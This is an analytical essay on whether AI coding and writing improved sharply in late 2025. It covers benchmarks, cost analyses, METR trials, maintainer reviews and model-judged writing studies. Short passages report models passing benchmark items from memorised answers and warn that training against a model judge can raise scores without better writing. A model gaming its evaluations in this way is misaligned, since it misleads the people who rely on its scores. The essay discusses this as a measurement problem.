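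None of these experiments on pass@k used a frontier model or an agent that works for hours. Dubois considers the question hard to answer scientifically. He thinks everything may already be present in some form after pretraining, but that reasoning training has clearly made models able to check and improve their own answers.

### Did longer time horizons cost more per task?

Models can also do better by using more computation on each answer. If that explained most of the recent progress, the gains would raise costs and would end once an agent cost as much as a person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs can rise either because the agent is doing a larger task or because it is using more computation on a task of the same size.

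Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suspected that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing larger tasks at a similar cost relative to human labor. For example, if a programmer costs $100 an hour, an agent that spends $3 on a one-hour task and $6 on a two-hour task costs 3% of the human price both times. If the next model needs $40 for the two-hour task, its cost has risen to 20% of the human price, and developers can repeat an increase like that only a few times. Redwood made an exception for results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more computation relative to human cost.

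Redwood Research later tested this with METR's data. For each frontier model, it compared the cost of compute with the cost of a person doing the same task, using successful attempts at tasks near the model's 50% time horizon. Compute cost about 3% as much as human labor for the latest models, and this ratio had not risen as time horizons grew. Redwood then counted an attempt as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. Even with a limit of 1/32, time horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months, much as they did without a limit.

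Ord had used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. He calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and that o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. The two analyses differ mainly in how they calculate cost. Ord took the budget per task that a model needed to reach a given time horizon and divided it by that horizon. But the budget has to cover the longest tasks the model completes, and most tasks use much less. In Redwood's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method would require a budget of over $10. Ord's figures for o3 and GPT-5 also relied on the prices of o1, a particularly expensive model.

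Redwood's method better measures what users pay for work that succeeds. But models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap, and the prices are estimates based on token counts. Including failed attempts raised the costs of early reasoning models, but costs still showed no upward trend.

When a test has a fixed set of questions, higher spending on inference cannot reflect larger tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the measured progress on one such test, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, was associated with higher spending on inference. It also found that the price of any given level of performance has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly argues, in reply to Ord, that smaller models soon match earlier, larger ones, so an expensive new ability need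 not stay expensive.

Extra computation is the weakest explanation for what programmers noticed in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 needed far fewer tokens than its predecessor to get the same score on real software bugs. GPT-5.2 Pro used more computation than the standard version but scored only about two points higher on Epoch AI's index. Similarly, Dubois says that doubling a later Pro model's thinking time may improve its answers only slightly, and he rarely finds it worth the wait.

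### How much the harness matters

METR has run the same models and tasks on two software platforms, its own Vivaria and Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR reports these time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

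Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect, and METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its instructions. The other models' differences could be due to chance, but they still affect how large the November jump appears. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose by 137% on Vivaria and by 65% on Inspect.

Both platforms used simple harnesses, but most programmers were using commercial ones, so in February 2026 METR's Nikola Jurkovic measured time horizons with Claude Code and Codex (listed in METR's *Notes*). According to Redwood Research, METR found that a larger token budget can lengthen a model's time horizon, but that the benefit is fairly limited in Claude Code.

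METR's tests would also not measure some of a commercial harness's advantages, such as the clarifying questions and editable plans in Claude Code's planning mode, because no user is there to answer questions or correct plans. A feature that saves programmers time by preventing misunderstandings might therefore leave the time horizon unchanged.

Surge AI's experiment suggests that gains from training carry over between harnesses. The model improved by more than 14 percentage points in each of two harnesses it had not used in training, one of which was Claude Code.

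### The coding overhang

If there was a coding overhang, programmers still had to learn how to get the most out of the models. Some techniques are very simple. Programmers report better results when they ask an agent to review its own code, or to try to break a security feature it has just built. Teams take longer to adapt because they designed their procedures for code that people write.

One programmer's experience with Opus 4.5 shows how much an agent's results can depend on the person using it. The agent had to restore a user's session after a lost connection. With the programmer's help, it wrote a correct plan, but it left out a crucial step when carrying it out. The programmer's tests caught the mistake, and the agent then proposed a different fix that ignored the plan. After the programmer told it to read the plan again, it corrected the code. Someone without good tests would have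 ended up with a broken feature and might have concluded that agents did not work.

An overhang would explain why fixed tests showed a modest change while users felt a large one, and why the excitement kept growing for weeks after the releases. But it can't be the whole explanation. When one programmer gave Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 the same test-conversion task, Opus 4.5 clearly did better, and better user habits could explain little of that difference.

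### Which explanation fits a jump within weeks

Changes in harnesses and in how people used the models best explain why many people felt the jump weeks after a release. Users get the benefits of training only when a developer releases a new model, and GPT-5.2 was the only major new model for programmers between the release of Opus 4.5 and the new year. Someone who felt a sudden improvement with Opus 4.5 in late December was probably benefiting from a better harness, new habits or more time to experiment.

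Reasoning training best explains why there was something to discover. It can make agents better at finishing long tasks without any change in pretraining, and developers can improve it quickly. Dubois reports that each round of changes takes months in the early stages of training but can take only days near the end. He also thinks that OpenAI's models became reliable enough for much of the company's own work around December 2025, although their abilities had been improving steadily. The near misses on DeepSWE show how modest improvements could carry models across such a threshold. Dubois works for OpenAI, but he has nothing obvious to gain from calling the progress steady.

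We can't say what share of the jump came from each cause, partly because the causes reinforce one another. Suppose an agent's success rate on a set of tasks is:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 45% | 70% |

The new model and the new harness together add 40 percentage points. If we change the model first, it adds 15 points and the harness adds 25. If we change the harness first, it adds 10 points and the model adds 30. Both calculations are correct, so even complete data would not give a single figure for how much each contributes.

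The public data are far from complete because few people have tested old models in new harnesses or new models in old ones. Developers also train models to work with particular harnesses. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task after Codex had shortened the task's history, so an older model in the same version of Codex would lack a skill that the harness relies on.

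## Trials and reviews of real software work

If coding agents began to work well in late 2025, programmers should then have finished real tasks faster, and project maintainers should have accepted more of the agents' code. Researchers have measured both speed and acceptance, but they have seldom used the same method before and after November 2025.

### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed bug fixes and features they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Without the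 coin flip, programmers might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was.

They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Those who used AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows what people expected and what happened, applied to a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
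|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after hours of using the tools. The testimony from late 2025 could contain the same error, because someone can feel 20% faster while working more slowly. It could still be right that AI improved, though, because if programmers overrate AI by the same amount every month, a sudden rise in their ratings reflects a real improvement.

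Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and had many unwritten conventions. The programmers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The setting was therefore hard for AI, and the results are compatible with large gains on small or unfamiliar projects. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation, so agents that also supplied these might have turned the slowdown into a gain.

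### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new programmers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

For the returning programmers, this would cut the one-hour task from 71 minutes to 49. But both intervals are consistent with no effect, and the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

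The larger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

An invented example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average saving of 35%. If the programmer submits only half of the second group, the trial measures a saving of about 27%. If the programmer submits none of that group, it measures 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

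TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the missing part from METR's published data. The overall time saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the programmers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. This raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%. The method can't account for gains outside the range in the data, such as those on tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

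Agents also make working time harder to define, because a programmer can do something else while an agent runs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, but then even more people might refuse to join.

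The second trial began three months before the November releases, and METR gives a single estimate for the whole period. Splitting the data at November might not reveal a jump even if one occurred. If better models led programmers to hold back more tasks from the trial, the measured saving could stay level or fall while AI became more useful.

### What maintainers would accept

Another way to measure real work is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept an agent's code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, and most had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

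The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the automatic tests did. Some changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

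These reasons show progress that is not visible in a pass rate. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many more of the unacceptable changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. Models were therefore getting closer to acceptable work through 2025, and another modest gain could have made many of the rejected changes acceptable.

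METR gave each agent only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after feedback, so the review doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The review is also weak evidence about the pace of progress. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that led at their release. The newest model in the review is Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so nobody has applied the same test to Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

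### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified also had faults. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers select 500 sound problems from a larger collection. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one particular implementation. In one case, they required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't request.

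Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on at least one of them included memorized information about the later version of the software.

These faults make the scores from late 2025 hard to interpret. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, and this may look like a slowdown only because about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could solve those problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the six-point rise would have removed more than two-thirds of the avoidable failures. If the models instead passed some flawed problems from memory, part of the rise was not progress. The scores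 could therefore understate a jump or exaggerate a small gain, so Opus 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 is weak evidence either way.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed a replacement that comes closer to a maintainer's judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines automatic tests with criteria such as code quality, style and keeping to the scope of the request.

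Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark, with more projects and more kinds of work, including security fixes. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. A change scores zero if it fails any essential criterion and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points, so a model's score is not the percentage of its changes that a maintainer would accept. For example, if 65% of a model's changes meet all the essential criteria and those changes earn 70% of the points on average, the model scores 45.5%.

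| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. So even the best models of late 2026 lose about half the points on demanding changes to real projects.

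The scores of the six models in the table are also closer together on version 1.1, where they span fewer than eight points, than on version 2.0, where they span almost 22. Someone who moved from the lowest-scoring model to Opus 5.5 might notice little difference on easier tasks and a large one on harder tasks. The comparison doesn't include the models of late 2025, so it can't show whether they produced such a jump.

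### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's researchers hand agents real work every day, and in November 2026 the company published estimates of how often the agents succeed, in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
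|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

This variation makes the trend harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed what they delegate. If these were the only two kinds of work and their success rates stayed fixed, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 60% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they came to trust them. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026,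 though these were customers rather than OpenAI's researchers.

Counting only unaided successes also understates usefulness. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If that still holds, counting assisted successes would more than double the success rate.

### Do these figures contradict the benchmark trends?

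Naam's argument against forecasts built on METR's graph is based on these figures and similar ones from Google. Benchmark scores imply that the best models of 1 September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which puts the companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the difference comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models each company used. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

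We can roughly check the OpenAI figure by fitting METR's logistic curve to the success rates in the table, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints):

| Implied time horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But it is far shorter than the tasks used in the fit, so small errors in the success rates would change it greatly.

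Differences between the tasks behind the two kinds of horizon could account for the ratio of 33. METR found that maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, which would explain part of the ratio if OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of researchers who know the code.

Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam lists among the critiques of the argument. METR designs its tasks to have solutions, but a researcher can ask an agent to fix a fault that lies elsewhere or to make an unworkable idea work. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 80 / 85, or 94%, of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If *β* in METR's formula is 1, the measured 80% horizon is a quarter as long as it would be without the impossible tasks.

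Together, these two effects would produce a ratio between 20 and 72, so the company data could be consistent with METR's. This doesn't prove consistency, because the share of impossible tasks is invented and OpenAI's human times are estimates. The success criteria also differ, since METR checks finished work automatically, while a researcher at OpenAI can step in before an agent has had time to correct its own mistake.

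Naam's argument is strongest as a warning about everyday use. A manager who expected an agent to finish a three-day research task four times out of five would be badly disappointed, whatever the reason. In October, OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on nearly two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The argument about the pace of progress depends more on the choice of the 80% threshold. In the rough fit, the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That growth is rapid, though slower than in METR's latest measurements, where the doubling time is 3.6 months. Reliability may be improving more slowly than the ability to succeed sometimes, as METR's data suggested in 2025. Changes in what researchers delegate could also produce this pattern.

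### Company records and the date of the change

OpenAI's success rates start in March 2026, too late to show what happened in November. Companies' records of output go back further and don't require anyone to work without AI. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from standard economic models that coding agents must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves if a line of code is worth as much as before, but others at METR disagree.

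That condition may not hold. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but bugs per developer, incidents per change and time spent on reviews had all grown several times faster than their output, so some of the extra code created work for other people.

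Anthropic's figure compares two periods more than a year apart, so it would be the same whether output had risen steadily or jumped in one month. Johnston and colleagues start their comparison at the right time and report that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five or six weeks. No measure of ability rose nearly as fast. The growth in tokens is consistent with agents becoming good enough for researchers to hand them far more work, but longer reasoning and running several agents at once would also raise the count. Without figures for earlier months, we can't tell whether use was already growing this quickly before the new models arrived.

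## Evidence on writing

A short story can't be tested by running it, as code can. On 11 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had trained a model for creative writing, and posted a story by the model about AI and grief. Altman called it the first piece of AI writing that had really struck him (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has trained a fiction writing AI model*, 2025). The novelist Jeanette Winterson found it "beautiful and moving", according to a headline reproduced in *ChatGPT Firm Reveals AI Model That Excels at Creative Writing*. The critic at ArtReview called it mediocre and desperate to be liked. OpenAI had not released the model, so readers could judge it only by this one story, which the company had chosen.

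### Why writing is harder to track than code

Without an automatic test, researchers depend on readers, who often disagree. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers trained in creative-writing master's programmes and 516 other college-educated people to compare short excerpts. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers but only 0.08 among the others, so one ordinary reader's choice is almost no help in predicting another's.

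Readers also found the same writing less authentic and less enjoyable if they thought AI had helped with it, according to research described in the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). Researchers therefore hide the source, but this doesn't work if readers recognise a model's habits. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with professional writers, lists repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral among these habits.

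Chakrabarty and colleagues ran their excerpts through software that detects AI writing. When models worked from an ordinary prompt, an excerpt rated as certainly AI had about one-sixth the odds of winning the trained writers' vote on style as one rated as certainly human. The other readers' votes were much less strongly related to the software's rating. If ordinary readers learn to spot the same habits in AI writing, a model could lose votes even if its writing doesn't change.

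### Expert readers before and after fine-tuning

In the same experiment, the 28 trained writers and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers also judged the excerpts, but never their own. The models first worked from the instructions given to the writers, with a few examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works and repeated the comparison.

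Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If the AI excerpt wins a share *p* of the comparisons, then:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the AI won 74% of the time. The researchers give the win rates after fine-tuning, and the earlier ones follow from their odds ratios:

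| Readers | Judged on | AI wins with an ordinary prompt | AI wins after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers | Style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), reports a larger swing among experts, from 17% to 62%. In interviews afterwards, expert writers who had preferred the AI's work said this had made them less confident in their own taste.

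Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Results were no better for authors with more text to train on. The detection software identified 97% of the excerpts as AI-generated before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between detectable AI style and the trained writers' dislike of the excerpts before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards.

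These results apply to short imitations whose content the researchers had specified in detail. They do not show that the fine-tuned model could plan a novel or develop its own voice.

### What ordinary readers prefer

Ordinary readers liked AI writing well before late 2025. University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* describes an experiment in which non-experts rated ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets as more moving and meaningful than the poets' own work.

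In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages. Of the more than 86,000 people who took it, 54% preferred the AI versions, according to CollabWORK Hiring Insights' *54% of readers preferred the AI writing*. SmarterX reports that the AI was Claude Opus 4.5 and that the human writers included Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel.

Many people voted, but they judged only a handful of passages, so the result is weaker than it looks. Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer* quotes the newspaper's explanation that the AI chose each human passage and then wrote its own version. The AI could therefore have chosen passages that were easy to improve on. A few sentences taken from a long book also lose much of their effect. The critic Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls the quiz a deeply defective experiment but thinks most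 people probably do prefer well-prompted AI prose.

The 57% that ordinary readers gave the 2024 models on quality and the 54% for Opus 4.5 don't form a trend, because Opus 4.5 was compared with much more famous writers in a different kind of test.

### Newer models and the judges that score them

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another model judge the writing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, found that its automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

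Averages like these can hide disagreement on the qualities that matter most in fiction. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares stories written from complete instructions with stories whose instructions arrived in stages. People and model judges both found that complete instructions produced better structure. On originality, the model judges slightly favoured instructions in stages. People favoured complete instructions, but that result could be due to chance. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings per item and found that model judges matched those ratings less well on answers that divided readers, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

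Small changes in wording can matter too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) first asked models which of two stories was more "creative", but switched to "better" after a pilot in which "creative" failed and "better" worked.

A model may also judge its own work. *POLARIS* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 as the judge, reports a long-story quality score of 72.4 for GPT-5.4 itself, 52.1 for a 9-billion-parameter model trained specifically for fiction, and 18.5 for a similar model without that training. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier research that found models favour their own text. The gain from 18.5 to 52.1 is therefore more trustworthy than GPT-5.4's lead, because the judge had written neither set of stories.

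*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) tests for particular features of effective fiction instead of relying on general model judges, which it argues cannot tell good writing from bad. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did well on clarity and consistency. But on a test of whether a passage leaves its mystery unresolved, both scored below 8%, while a model trained to write books scored 32.2%. The researchers suspect that training for general assistance causes this weakness, because it teaches models to answer questions promptly when a novelist would often delay the answer.

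### Sameness across models

A reader comparing two excerpts cannot tell whether a model writes much the same thing every time. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their similarity. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most answers involved a river.

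Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison behind these numbers. Jiang and colleagues had used a baseline of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers, so the studies don't show whether a group of people would have given more varied answers.

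The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 recent models, compared with 90.2% of answers from 43 open models in the earlier data. This drop is not good evidence of improvement, because the models and the wording of the request both differ. Schaeffer and colleagues could make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

### Professional documents

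GDPval comes closest to a continuous record because OpenAI has reported scores on it for several generations of models. It covers 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. For the 220 tasks used for the main results, other professionals compare unlabeled work by a human expert and a model and choose the better one. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

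BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives the score for GPT-4o. The later scores come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Release | Wins or ties against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
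| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score rose by 25 points in 15 months. At that rate, it would have reached about 46% in December 2025, but GPT-5.2 scored 25 points above that. This is a much larger departure from trend than Claude Opus 4.5 showed on METR's time horizons.

Several details make the jump look larger than it was:

- **Ties.** Clear wins rose from 35.5% to 49.8%, while ties rose from about 3% to 21%. More than half of the gain came from ties. A tie is still better than a loss, but a sixfold increase could partly reflect a change in how graders used that option.
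- **Other companies' models.** Claude Opus 4.1 had already scored 47.6% in the original tests. Measured from the best model available in August, the gain by December was 23 points instead of 32.
- **Formatting.** GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs. A prompt that told it to check its layout raised its win rate by 5 points. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked.
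- **Targeted training.** In the podcast interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed, OpenAI's Yann Dubois confirms that the company actively works to improve performance in the kinds of work that GDPval covers.

GDPval also provides little evidence about prose. Its tasks include spreadsheets, slides and diagrams, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that all models had low win rates on text-only work.

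The series is hard to extend beyond April 2026. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, cover other kinds of professional work but omit GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap means the newer model would win about 44% of direct comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work.

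### Did prose improve in late 2025?

GPT-5.2 made OpenAI's largest recorded gain on professional documents, but its prose got worse. Users complained that its writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Sam Altman had no commercial reason to invent this problem, but in January 2026 he admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing by putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

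The decline didn't last. In April 2026, Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) rated GPT-5.5 better at writing than any OpenAI model since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had about the same pretraining loss, lower than GPT-5.2's, so writing quality may depend more on pretraining than programming ability does. GPT-4o does not fit this explanation, because its loss was close to GPT-5.2's.

There is no good evidence that late 2025 brought a jump in prose comparable to the one programmers reported in coding, and the prose of OpenAI's models got worse. There is too little evidence about other companies' models to rule out a jump. None of these studies had the same expert readers judge prose from models released before and after November 2025. The strongest comparison with human writers used models from 2024, and the largest vote tested only one model, on very short passages.

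GDPval has too few data points to fit a reliable trend. All the scores in the table come from OpenAI, its models had different tools at different times, and scores above 80% leave little room to measure further gains. No comparable series exists for prose itself. We also can't assume that trends in other measures apply to writing, because Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in maths and programming and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

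### Training without checkable answers

Developers can apply reinforcement learning to writing if they replace the automatic test with a judge, in one of two ways. With a rubric, a model receives a list of criteria, such as whether each character has a distinct voice, and scores every attempt against the list. With a learned judge, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to predict their choices. A common formula for this is:

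chance that a reader prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A leads by one point, readers should prefer it about 73% of the time. Once the judge can assign scores, the rest of the training works as it does for code.

The approach relies on judging being easier than writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* gives some support for this. Post-training made models' stories more predictable but hardly changed their preferences between other stories. A model that writes predictably can therefore still prefer a less predictable story when judging.

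*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) shows that such training can produce gains that people notice. The researchers used rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of answers from the trained and original models. The annotators preferred the trained model's answers 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on about 71% of the pairs. These human ratings matter because the researchers' other scores came from model judges, and a model can learn to score well with a judge without writing better. The result doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain, since a small model has more room to improve.

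The same process could also teach a model bad habits. Suppose a judge recognises the better of two plots 55% of the time but recognises the version with more striking images 95% of the time. If it rewards both qualities, training will push the model towards striking images much more consistently than towards good plots. The judge's scores will rise as the stories fill with metaphors, but readers may enjoy the first few stories and then tire of the style.

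Dubois says that developers could use most of their evaluation methods for training almost unchanged, and that benchmarks therefore become obsolete quickly. If a writing benchmark uses a model as its judge and the developer has trained with a similar judge, a higher score may partly measure how well the tested model has learned to write what the judge scores highly.

### Latent ability or a lack of checks?

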